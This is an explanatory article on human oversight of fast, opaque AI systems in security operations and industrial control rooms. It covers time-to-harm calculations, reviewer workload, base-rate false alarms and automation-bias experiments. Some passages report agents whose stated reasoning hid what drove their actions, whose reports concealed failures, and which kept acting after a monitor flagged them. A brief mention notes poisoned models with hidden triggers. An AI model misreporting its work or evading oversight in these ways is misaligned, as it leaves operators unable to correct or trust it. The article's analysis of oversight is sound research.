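# Human Oversight of Fast and Opaque AI Decisions in IT and Industrial Control

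## Security teams, industrial plants and the human checks they rely on

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) in computing and industry means the arrangements that let people see, understand and, where necessary, stop what automated systems do to networks and machinery. It matters in both information technology (IT) and operational technology (OT). IT is the computers, networks and software that handle information. OT is the hardware and software that monitor or control physical processes, as in power grids, water works and factories. In IT, AI systems now sort security alerts, cut suspect machines off from a network and change configurations. In some plants, AI systems also adjust the physical process.

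Some of these systems act faster than a person can follow, and for reasons a person cannot easily discover. How much this matters depends on the stage at which people checked decisions before the systems were introduced, which was rather different in security teams and control rooms.

### One alert in a security operations centre

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks, investigates alerts and responds. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, calls the SOC the "operational focal point" for that work. The team works mostly from logs, the records that computers keep of logins, connections and programs started. A security information and event management (SIEM) platform collects logs from across a network in one place so that a human team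 can navigate them, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025).

Suppose a laptop in an accounts department starts opening connections at two in the morning to file servers it has never used. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the stages that follow.

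Software does most of the detection. There are generally so many suspicious events that NIST advises organisations to filter them automatically down to a number people can review. When a laptop's behaviour matches a rule in the SIEM, the system raises an alert and may open a ticket. Up to this point, the only human decisions are those made by whoever wrote and tuned the rule.

Next, in triage, an analyst checks whether the alert is real, how severe it looks and how urgently it needs a response. A misconfigured backup job might produce the same pattern, so the analyst compares the activity with known false alarms and with the organisation's criteria for an incident, and declares an incident if the activity meets them. The new incident is then ranked against the others. NIST counts this ranking among "perhaps the most critical decision points" in the process, and advises against handling incidents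 in order of arrival. The rank depends on the importance of the affected machine, the stage the attack has reached and the prospects of recovery.

During the investigation, the analyst reconstructs the sequence of events, looks for the root cause and searches other likely targets for the same signs. A superficial search can leave the attacker active elsewhere in the network. The team must also decide whether to disconnect the laptop at once, which limits what it learns about the intruder, or to wait and watch, which gives the intruder time to reach other systems.

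Then somebody has to approve the response. An analyst may well have the authority to act on one laptop. For a file server that the whole finance department uses, the decision may go to senior management, who in many organisations decide on high-impact steps such as shutting down a critical service. Most incident response policies name the roles that may disconnect equipment or switch it off. Containment starts only after approval and limits the attack, for example by isolating a computer or disabling an account. During the recovery that follows, staff check the backups for signs of tampering, restore or rebuild the machine, change passwords and confirm with its owner that it works normally.

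People make decisions at several points in the process, but the most important check for fast automation is the approval between investigation and containment, when someone who has seen the evidence agrees to an action before it takes effect.

Security teams had already given up part of that check before AI agents arrived. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platforms run "playbooks", lists of actions that start when a specified event occurs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) gives the example of isolating the source of an event in the network, and says such actions complement human responders rather than replace them. NIST similarly suggests that organisations consider letting tools quarantine malware or move a compromised machine to an isolated network automatically, provided that human handlers can still choose containment actions manually.

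### One alarm in a control room

In a control room, by contrast, the automation runs all the time and a person steps in when it fails. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes the basic unit, the control loop. In a waterworks, for instance, a sensor measures the level in a storage tank and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares it with a target value, called the set point, and sends a command to an actuator, here the motor of the inlet valve. The level changes and the loop repeats. Cycle times in such systems range from milliseconds to minutes.

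No one approves the valve's individual movements. NIST notes that people may be unable to meet the timing requirements of a process reliably and consistently, so automatic controllers may be necessary. The operator follows the process on a human-machine interface (HMI), a set of screens that show the state of the process and let operators and engineers change set points and control algorithms. Most plants of this sort can also run in manual mode, with people in complete control.

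If the inlet valve sticks open, the level keeps rising even though the controller keeps sending the command to close, and the HMI sounds an alarm. The word "alarm" has a narrower meaning in industrial control than in ordinary speech. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, written by a former inspector of the British safety regulator, defines it as an audible or visual sign of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a response by a person". If nobody can define the response, the signal should not be an alarm.

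*Human Factors*, a guide from the British oil and gas safety body Step Change in Safety, divides the operator's response into detection, diagnosis, planning and action. The operator notices the alarm, works out that the valve has stuck, chooses between closing another valve upstream and starting a drain pump, and carries out that choice. The person makes decisions during diagnosis and planning. The guide relates all four steps to the time available for responding, which here depends on how soon the tank will overflow. If it overflows in ten minutes and the four steps take fifteen, the alarm comes too late for the operator to prevent it. Some plants therefore also have a safety instrumented system (SIS), a separate automatic system that brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a set limit.

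Industrial plants stopped requiring human approval of each action long ago, for good reasons. But the engineers who let a controller operate the valve had specified its behaviour in advance. They could read the logic, test it against the process and predict what the controller would do at a given level. People who argue that plants have always trusted machines can easily overlook this condition.

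### The layers of an industrial site

Engineers use the Purdue model, a widely accepted scheme, to sort the devices and networks of a company's industrial site into levels. These run from machinery at the bottom, such as the tank's sensor, to the business offices at the top, which include the accountant's laptop.

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small industrial computer that runs the control program for a machine or a line, and a remote terminal unit (RTU) does similar work at an outlying site. Supervisory systems sit above them. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) covers dispersed equipment such as pipelines and power lines, while a distributed control system (DCS) runs production at a single location such as a refinery. A historian is a database of past process measurements.

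In December 2025 the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and seven other agencies published joint guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They used the Purdue model to show where AI is or might be used in critical infrastructure.

| Purdue level | Typical equipment | Example uses of AI in the joint guidance |
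|---|---|---|
| 0. Field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Data for training predictive models and for spotting deviations |
| 1. Local controllers | PLCs, RTUs | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2. Local supervisory systems | SCADA, DCS, HMIs | Models that find early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3. Site-wide systems | Historians, production management software | Forecasts of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
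| 4 and 5. Business networks | Office and enterprise IT | Language models and agents for business processes; threat detection across IT and OT data |

According to the agencies, predictive models, which estimate a value or category from data, typically work at levels 0 to 3 of this scheme. Large language models, which generate text in response to text, typically work at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the plant. The agencies' examples include both established and potential uses, so they do not show how common any of them is.

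At levels 2 and 3, the models in these examples mostly inform a person, but at level 1 some modern controllers run a learned model right next to the equipment it affects. The agencies also list autonomous defence of both OT and IT systems among the functions of the business levels, so a security tool running on the office network can have consequences at much lower levels.

### Why the same action costs more in a plant

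If a security tool isolates an accounts laptop, someone loses a morning's work, but if it isolates the operator's workstation at a water works while a valve is stuck, nobody in the control room can see the tank. NIST lists blocked or delayed information, which can lead to "loss of view and loss of control", among the incidents that owners of operational technology (OT) should expect. Defensive measures can cause this kind of incident, as can attackers.

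In IT, the first concern is the confidentiality and integrity of data, and the main risk is a delay to business operations. In OT, human safety comes first and protection of the process second, and failures can injure people, wreck equipment, pollute the surroundings or stop production. NIST says that any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable.

IT departments and industrial plants also differ in how easily they can restart a system. IT staff routinely reboot a malfunctioning server. Many industrial processes run continuously, however, and operators often cannot restart the control system without affecting production, so they plan outages days or weeks ahead.

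Change management, the procedure for testing, approving and recording changes to systems, also differs between IT and OT. IT departments usually install software updates promptly, often with automated tools. In OT, both the vendor and the plant's owner need to test an update thoroughly before deploying it in stages, and the system may need to be revalidated afterwards. OT components stay in service for 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five in IT, and some run on operating systems that their makers no longer support. An AI system that changes settings many times a day fits badly into a procedure designed for a few carefully prepared changes a year.

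These contrasts all involve time to harm, the interval between a wrong action and damage that is too late to prevent or undo. In IT this interval is often long because an administrator can reconnect a laptop or reopen an account, although nobody can recall leaked data. In OT it depends on the process. A large tank may give an operator half an hour to act, and a fast-spinning turbine far less.

### Rules, models and agents

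"Automation" covers systems that raise different problems for a supervisor. Fixed automation follows rules that a person wrote. Examples include SOAR playbooks, ladder logic (a common way of programming PLCs) and some safety instrumented systems. When a rule produces the wrong result, an engineer can read it and find the faulty line.

A learned predictive model has no such line, because machine learning derives the relation between inputs and outputs from data rather than explicit programming. The model can capture complex interactions that no engineer wrote down, but its accuracy can decline when the plant changes and new data no longer resemble the training data, which engineers call drift. According to the December 2025 guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, developers also usually build some randomness into large language models, so the same input does not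 always produce the same output.

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions through software tools without a human directing each step. The fullest official description is in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom and published in May 2026. An agent built on a language model combines the model with tools, outside data sources, memory and a way of planning. Its designer supplies triggers, access rights and a goal, such as minimising server downtime, and the system works out the steps. Some agents can create sub-agents for parts of the task. Unlike the designer of a playbook, who knows its actions in advance, the designer of an agent knows only which actions its permissions allow.

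Systems also differ in whether they give advice or act. A predictive model might recommend replacing a bearing next month. In the December 2025 guidance, the agencies call such a system passive because engineers can put its recommendations through the normal change procedure. The same kind of model inside a controller may act on the process directly. The agencies urge caution with these active systems because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

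Security teams use AI both to give advice and to take action. The preliminary NIST draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) describes AI that separates real threats from noise and suggests what to do during an attack. It also lists automated lockdown and reports that some teams are experimenting with groups of agents that identify attacks, act against them and check one another's work.

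### In, on and out of the loop

Three terms describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, an action waits for a person's approval, as when a manager agrees to isolate the finance server. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, which is roughly the operator's role at the water works. With the human out of the loop, nobody is in a position to intervene before the system's action takes effect, and people find out later from the logs or the damage.

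People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. NIST, for example, also describes a human as in the loop when sensors only report to a monitoring station and a person analyses the readings and responds. One person can also hold two positions at once. The water works operator is on the loop for the tank's level over the next 15 minutes, but out of the loop for any single valve movement.

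Each arrangement needs its own controls, so the May 2026 guidance treats approval of decisions, live monitoring with the power to interrupt, and audit and reversal afterwards as separate points of human control. An organisation chart does not show which of them works in practice. For example, if a tool isolates a machine in two seconds and the analyst on duty needs two minutes to read the alert, the analyst is nominally on the loop but cannot intervene in time.

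### Speed and opacity

The first difficulty with AI in these settings is speed. In the May 2026 guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agentic processes "can outpace human monitoring capability", so malicious behaviour or a model's fabrications may go unnoticed. The December 2025 guidance also includes the opposite concern, that AI systems may be too slow for the strict timing of some industrial processes. A language model that takes three seconds to answer would be useless in a loop that runs in milliseconds, but it could still issue a dozen commands before an operator had understood the first.

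The second part is opacity, the difficulty of finding out why a system took a particular decision. According to the May 2026 guidance, agents' actions and decision-making "can be opaque", which makes them hard to understand, monitor and audit. One reason the agencies give is that agents may start secondary tasks or pass work down chains of sub-agents that operators do not always see. Another is that identical prompts can lead to different actions, so an investigator may be unable to reproduce a mistake. The agencies add that logs can be so long and repetitive that the useful part is hard to extract. Megas and colleagues write more broadly that AI systems tend to be more opaque and harder to predict than other computer systems, and their faults harder to diagnose.

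These are expert warnings about what can happen, not evidence of how often it does. They also cover two separate problems, speed and opacity. A protective relay, a device that disconnects electrical equipment when it detects a fault, can act without instructions from the control centre, but any engineer can read its settings. A maintenance model may be thoroughly opaque and still do little harm, because its forecast concerns next month and a technician has time to measure the vibration. Oversight is hardest when an active system is both fast and opaque, because the person watching has no time to examine a decision and would find little explanation even with more time. Better explanations would reduce only the opacity, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners call it an open question whether current explainability tools would be adequate for OT.

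## Why speed and opacity weaken oversight: the theoretical case

An analyst can be on duty with the alert open on the screen and still have no influence on what an AI system does next. Researchers on human oversight have described the conditions under which a supervisor can reduce a risk. Several of these conditions can be checked with arithmetic, and a fast or opaque system can leave them unmet even when no one on the shift makes a mistake.

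### What a supervisor needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the premise that oversight exists to reduce risk, and name four conditions a person must meet to do that. The person needs causal power, meaning they can do something that changes the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives them no such power, and Sterz and colleagues call it a "pseudo-option". They also need epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to recognise the risk and know what would reduce it. They need self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it through, which exhaustion or a very dull job can take away. Finally, they need fitting intentions, because someone who does not care about the risk will not reduce it.

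Competence is missing from the list because it largely consists of the other conditions. A competent person knows what to do and is able to do it. Time is missing too, but Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as a threat to both knowledge and power. An operator may not learn enough to judge a warning in a few seconds, or may fail to press an override that works only for a split second. The practical conditions to check in a SOC or control room are therefore power to change the outcome, information, competence and time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has nearly the same list and adds that approval becomes "largely formal" when the conditions are absent. For example, a manager called at two in the morning to approve isolating the finance server has the authority to refuse, but cannot judge the request if it contains only the server's name and the words "high confidence".

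A separate line of work, on "meaningful human control", grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the term to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later proposed two conditions for it. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances (*Meaningful human control*, 2021). According to Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, a system tracks a reason if it would behave differently were the reason different. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and be in a position to bear moral responsibility for it.

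A security tool that isolates a control-room workstation exactly as it would an accounts laptop fails the tracking condition, because its behaviour does not reflect the most important reason for caution, which is that someone needs that screen to see the tank. A tool designed to account for that reason could meet the condition without anyone watching it in real time. Meaningful human control is therefore broader than the requirement Sterz and colleagues describe, which concerns the person on duty.

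Both approaches hold that people should be responsible only for what they can control. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who lacks causal power, knowledge or self-control is not morally responsible for the outcome. Organisations may blame that person anyway. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites the legal scholar Fink's warning that the human overseer may become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures that nobody in that position could have prevented.

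### The time condition

For a person to prevent harm from an action that has already begun, the following must hold:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

Plant engineers have used a version of this condition for years. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, describe how the engineering firm Amec Foster Wheeler estimates the time available. The engineers take the value at which a process becomes dangerous, subtract the value at which the alarm sounds, and divide by the rate of change. They then check the result in a simulation of the plant. An industry guideline recommends counting an alarm as a layer of protection only if the operator has at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond. In the paper's three scenarios, from a distillation column at a chemical plant, the operator had much less time than that, so the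 alarms did not qualify.

One of the three works as an OT example. The refrigerant valve on a condenser closes, and the gas leaving a compressor heats up. The gas normally leaves at 62°C, the alarm sounds at 80°C and the design limit is 120°C. The other numbers here are illustrative. If the temperature rises by 4°C a minute, the operator has (120 − 80) ÷ 4 = 10 minutes after the alarm to act before the gas reaches the design limit. The gas will already have been warming for four and a half minutes when the alarm sounds.

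Suppose an automatic energy-saving function closed the valve. If the function follows a written rule, the operator might find the rule in two minutes and see why it applied. If the function is a learned model, the operator may first have to rule out a faulty sensor and a stuck valve, which takes six minutes.

Suppose an AI agent told to free up storage space deletes one backup copy a second. After four minutes, it will reach the only intact copies of the finance database. An analyst gets an alert after one minute but needs five more to establish that the deletions are not routine clean-up, which is two minutes too late to save those copies.

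| Illustrative times in minutes | Compressor, written rule | Compressor, learned model | Backup deletion by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Understand | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Decide | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Act | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Total needed | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Time available | 10 | 10 | 4 |

In the compressor case, opacity alone makes the operator too late, since the process moves no faster in the second column than in the first. In the backup case, speed has cut the time available and opacity has raised the time needed. Each problem also makes the other worse. While the analyst spends five minutes working out what the agent is doing, it deletes another 300 copies, so the analyst has more to understand.

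People do not always have to understand an action before stopping it. When stopping is cheap and safe, an operator can trip the compressor, or an analyst can suspend the agent's credentials, and investigate afterwards. Having time to understand the action matters most when stopping it is expensive or dangerous, which is more common in a continuous process than on an office network.

Information also has to arrive early enough for supervisors to act on it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a product of a 2025 Dagstuhl research seminar, point out that the delay between a warning sign and the failure limits what a supervisor can do about it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which is about AI agents working inside the companies that build them, treats the whole interval until people review and fix a problem as a period of unintended delegation, during which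 the agents can go on acting even when a monitor has correctly flagged the problem. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stop switches and rollbacks may not be effective for agents, and may be impossible for consequential, irreversible actions. An irreversible action leaves no interval for correction, so only a check beforehand helps.

When a person must approve an AI system's actions beforehand, the system's mistakes can't take effect while they await review. In security work, however, an intruder can move on to other machines while a containment request waits for a manager. A SOC therefore has to compare the harm from a wrong containment with the harm from a late one. The answer depends on how fast intruders actually move, which has to be measured.

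### Where opacity comes from

"Opacity" covers several different obstacles to understanding, and some of them are much more tractable than others.

Opacity is hardest to remove when it comes from learned parameters, the numerical values that training sets inside a model. Software can estimate which inputs influenced a decision, but Gaube and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that explanations and transparency do not guarantee meaningful understanding or reliable intervention. More time may not help the person overseeing the system much, because a short, accurate explanation of the decision may not exist.

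Varying outputs make a system harder to learn about through testing. If an agent takes a destructive action once in every thousand runs of the same task, a team that runs the task a hundred times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it.

Delegation spreads the reasons for a decision over several components. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes systems in which separate models plan, execute and evaluate, and information can get lost between them before a person sees any output. For example, a planning agent might ask for old accounts to be tidied up. A second agent could take this to mean accounts that nobody has logged into for 90 days, and a third could disable them, including the account that runs the nightly backup. Each step would look reasonable by itself, and no single record would contain the mistake. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on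 Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that whoever operates the layer coordinating the agents should maintain oversight across the whole chain, which would at least make someone responsible for reconstructing what happened.

Logs can also be too large to read. They may contain everything relevant, but a person reading one line a second would need almost 14 hours to read 50,000 lines. This is the most ordinary of the obstacles and probably the easiest to reduce, with better filtering and summaries.

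A supervisor can save time by relying on an agent's own account of its actions, but cannot be sure that the account is right. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' stated reasoning did not reflect what had driven their actions and their reports concealed failures. An agent may also misrepresent what a software tool returned.

### The workload condition

Even when each decision is slow and clear enough to review, there may be too many of them. If agents propose 600 actions an hour and each takes two minutes to review, each hour's actions take 1,200 minutes to review. Twenty reviewers can keep up only if they work without pause. If each spends 15 minutes of every hour on breaks, handovers and questions, the team needs 27 reviewers.

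Those figures also depend on proposals arriving evenly. Security alerts tend to come in bursts, and a team with no slack cannot clear the backlog from a burst until the flow falls below its normal level. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* calls this saturation. A surge of flags delays review until human action is no longer timely, even if every flag is correct. Time in the queue counts towards the time to notice, so the workload condition then turns into the time condition.

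Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, did a similar calculation at the US Army Research Laboratory for tools that flag unusual network traffic. The calculation started from a network receiving 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets (the small units in which networks carry data) an hour. If the tools raised false alarms on 0.37% of packets, analysts would face some 443,000 false alarms an hour. At 12 alerts per analyst per hour, checking them would take almost 37,000 analysts on every shift. Erbacher acknowledges that analysing whole sessions instead of packets reduces the problem, and no organisation would send each flagged packet to a person. But the example shows how a false-alarm rate that sounds small in a research paper can produce more alerts than people could check.

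An overloaded team can keep up by spending less time on each item. Ten reviewers facing 600 proposals an hour have one minute for each instead of two, and the organisation will still record 600 approvals. Mitchell and colleagues call it "approval fatigue" when people who approve prompt after prompt stop paying close attention.

Sampling is another option, but it is better at catching repeated faults than single disastrous actions. One person can properly check 5% of the 600 actions, so a single disastrous action has a 5% chance of being reviewed. If the same fault affects 20 actions, the chance of sampling at least one of them is about 64%, though most of the 20 will probably have taken effect before a reviewer sees it. Baum and colleagues describe this as a structural dilemma for AI agents. Reviewing every action defeats the purpose of delegating to an agent, while reviewing patterns is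 too coarse to catch harm that becomes visible only in hindsight. They conclude that some of the oversight must happen before the agent starts, when people set limits on what it may do and decide when it must stop and ask.

### The base-rate problem

Most events on a computer network are harmless, so even a very good detector can raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 events are malicious, and a detector catches 99% of malicious events and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. It would raise about 10 true alarms and 100 false ones.

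- Real alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alarms: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9
- Share of alarms that are real: 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 99.9) = about 9%

People tend to expect a figure near 99%. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy because it ignores how rare the malicious events were. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied the same reasoning to a small installation with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% at the stricter false-alarm rate reduced the share of real alarms only from 66% to 58%, so Axelsson identified false alarms as the limiting factor.

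The figures in both examples are assumptions, but developers have run into the problem in practice. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for attackers who misuse a computer's own legitimate commands. The detector produced far more false positives than its developers had expected, which they later attributed to the base rate. They advised tolerating the false positives and having human analysts sift through them, because tuning them away would risk missing real attacks.

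That advice makes sense only if analysts sift the alerts. If the detector in the first example triggers containment directly, it isolates about 110 machines or accounts, 100 of them by mistake. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting on every signal is costly but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

The same numbers imply about ten wrong isolations for every right one, so as a rough rule, automatic containment is worthwhile only if a right isolation prevents more than ten times the harm that a wrong one does. Isolating an accounts laptop easily meets this condition, but isolating an operator's workstation at a water works may never meet it.

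Organisations can also raise the share of alarms that are real by adding a second check. If another detector with the same error rates examines the 110 alarms, and its errors are independent of the first one's, about 9.8 real alarms and one false alarm remain, so about 91% of the remaining alarms are real. Human triage has traditionally served as the second check. Removing it to gain speed affects the accuracy of containment as well as its timing, unless another independent check replaces it. A second model that uses the same logs is a poor substitute, because an unusual but harmless event is likely to cause a false alarm in both.

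### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

All these calculations treat the supervisor's abilities as fixed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London writing mainly about process plants, argued that automation changes the supervisor too, mostly for the worse. In Bainbridge's account, designers regard the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. This leaves the operator with the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, including taking over when something goes wrong.

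Loss of skill is the best-known irony of automation. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring an automated process may no longer be able to control it well. Yet operators have to take over when the process is behaving abnormally, which requires more skill than usual.

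Knowledge fades as well. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they develop a working understanding of a plant by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Operators also need a running picture of the current state of the process. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop this picture. Someone who has to take over suddenly lacks it and must act on minimal information. Years of successful automation therefore lengthen the time to understand in the time condition.

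Watching for rare faults is no easier. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making them write down readings does not solve this, because people can record numbers without noticing what they mean. Automatic control may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond recovery.

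The part of Bainbridge's argument that applies most directly to AI concerns whether a person can check a computer's decisions. When decisions can be fully specified, a computer makes them faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so the person cannot verify in real time that it is following its rules. The supervisor can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable in general. But if the organisation installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear whose judgement should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge called this supervision "an impossible task". For people to follow the computer's decisions in detail, it has to use methods and a speed that they can follow, even if that is less efficient.

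Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents and write that "oversight degrades the overseer". Much of the evidence in their position paper comes from writing, programming and other office work. In a SOC, the concern would be that junior analysts learn to recognise attacks by working through routine alerts. If an AI system handles those, the organisation may have nobody in ten years who can judge the difficult ones. This is plausible, but it is an inference from Bainbridge's reasoning.

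Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* proposes remedies that keep automation in place, including regular practice on simulators, periods of manual control during a shift and systems that fail obviously. Its last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

### The objection from older automation

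Machines have long acted faster than people, often safely. A protective relay disconnects a faulty power line before anyone in the control room could read a message about it, and intrusion blockers drop network traffic in fractions of a second. One objection is that if these devices are acceptable, speed cannot be the problem with AI.

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* calls for a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, to failures that develop within seconds. It adds that if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) likewise accepts that power grids may balance loads within milliseconds without a person involved, provided that the design and safeguards ensure safety.

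The reply to the objection depends on that proviso. A relay follows a simple rule, and engineers verify the rule and check the relay's timing before it goes into service. *Configuring the safety program*, a manual for industrial safety controllers, instructs engineers to assume the longest possible response time and make sure it is shorter than the time the process can safely run uncontrolled. Engineers have therefore met the time condition in advance. They did the understanding and deciding months or years before the fault, without time pressure, and left the noticing and acting to a machine.

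Intrusion blockers fit the reply less well. Many look for signatures, patterns defined in advance as hostile, which an analyst can read. But attackers change their methods, so the signatures need frequent updates, and nobody can test each one against all the legitimate traffic it will meet. Security tools have not always relied on fixed rules, either. Axelsson notes that the early anomaly detectors, which flag unusual behaviour, were all self-learning. The important difference from intrusion blockers is that the alarms in Axelsson's scenario went to a security officer, who could ignore them.

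In *Cybersecurity AI*, a roboticist's critique of security marketing, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) distinguishes automation, which executes predefined tasks, from autonomy, which adapts to situations its designers never programmed. Narrow learned models fall in between. Suppose a small model that has stopped learning reads four sensors and sets one valve. Engineers can divide each sensor's range into ten levels and test all 10,000 combinations, which takes ten seconds at 1,000 tests a second. They cannot read the model's reasoning, but they know what it does across its range, apart from surprises between the tested levels. With ten sensors, testing all ten billion combinations takes almost four months, and with 20 sensors it is infeasible.

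The reply holds in part for narrow models. Exhaustive testing can replace readable rules if the inputs are few, the output has firm bounds and nobody retrains the model without repeating the tests. Changes in the plant can still take the model outside the tested conditions. Sharma and Pursiainen add that an attacker who tampers with the training data can produce a model that appears normal until it meets a hidden trigger. They point to international technical guidance on surrounding AI-controlled equipment with safety functions that do not use AI. Engineers must then verify the simple device that enforces the safety limit, which they know how to do, but they can accept some uncertainty about the model.

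The reply barely holds for general-purpose agents. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list every possible action sequence and failure of a system designed to work without step-by-step instructions. Verification beforehand can cover an agent's permissions and limits, but not its decisions.

### What the calculations leave open

The theory sets out necessary conditions for oversight. If a person needs eight minutes but has only four, oversight cannot work, and no experiment is needed to show this. But measurements are needed to establish how long an analyst takes to understand an agent's action and how much a good explanation shortens that time. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate, and had to rely on research on industrial plants instead.

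The calculations also cannot show how much an organisation loses when review disappears. That depends equally on how often the AI system is wrong and how many of its errors a person would have caught. An agent taking 600 actions an hour takes more than five million a year, so one serious error in a million actions would mean about five a year, and one in a thousand would mean more than 5,000. Sterz and colleagues describe the evidence on human reviewers as mixed, with operators finding a system's mistakes in some studies and relying on it too heavily in others. Even a competent supervisor with enough time and full information may accept a wrong recommendation, a tendency known as automation bias, and only experiments can show how often that happens.

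## Experiments on people who supervise automated decisions

Researchers study human supervisors by planting mistakes in automated advice and counting how many people catch them. A good experiment also gives the same cases to people who work without the advice, because some cases are difficult for everyone. If 40% of analysts miss an attack that an AI system has labelled harmless, and 15% miss it without the label, the label accounts for the difference of 25 percentage points.

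### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example when an analyst isolates a healthy server because an AI system reports malware on it. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the system failed to flag it. A "harmless" verdict on a real attack can cause either error, because it is both wrong advice and a missed alarm.

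Researchers often measure over-reliance as the share of wrong recommendations that people follow. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) also measures how often people fail to follow correct recommendations. Without this second measure, a person who rejected every recommendation would appear to supervise perfectly.

Much of the early work came from aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people on a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the aid. The students without it did better, even though the aid was very reliable. Another report on this research, *Automation*, attributes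 the omission errors (failures to respond to events the aid did not flag) to the aid itself, because both groups faced identical events. It also says that people with the aid did modestly better on events where the aid made no mistake. Whether such an aid does more good than harm therefore depends on how often it is wrong and how serious its mistakes are.

### The annotation experiment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), cites a much larger experiment in its discussion of automation bias. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 online workers in the United States to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a value above it that was supposedly extracted by AI, and had to say whether the value was correct. The researchers had written the values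 themselves, which let them control the errors. Only the last seven values counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong.

Beck and colleagues randomly varied three things. Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. Half saw three correct suggestions at the start, and the other half saw three wrong ones. Half could earn a bonus by finishing among the most accurate 10%.

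Neither the bonus nor the opening suggestions had a meaningful effect. Having to type a correction made people reject fewer suggestions. They accepted more wrong values, as the paper's abstract warns, but they also changed fewer values that were already right. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Accuracy was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it, and a statistical model that controlled for participants' characteristics showed no difference.

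Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. A survey about AI had been completed a week earlier by 1,230 of them, and those who viewed AI favourably missed more of the wrong suggestions. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people may explain the difference.

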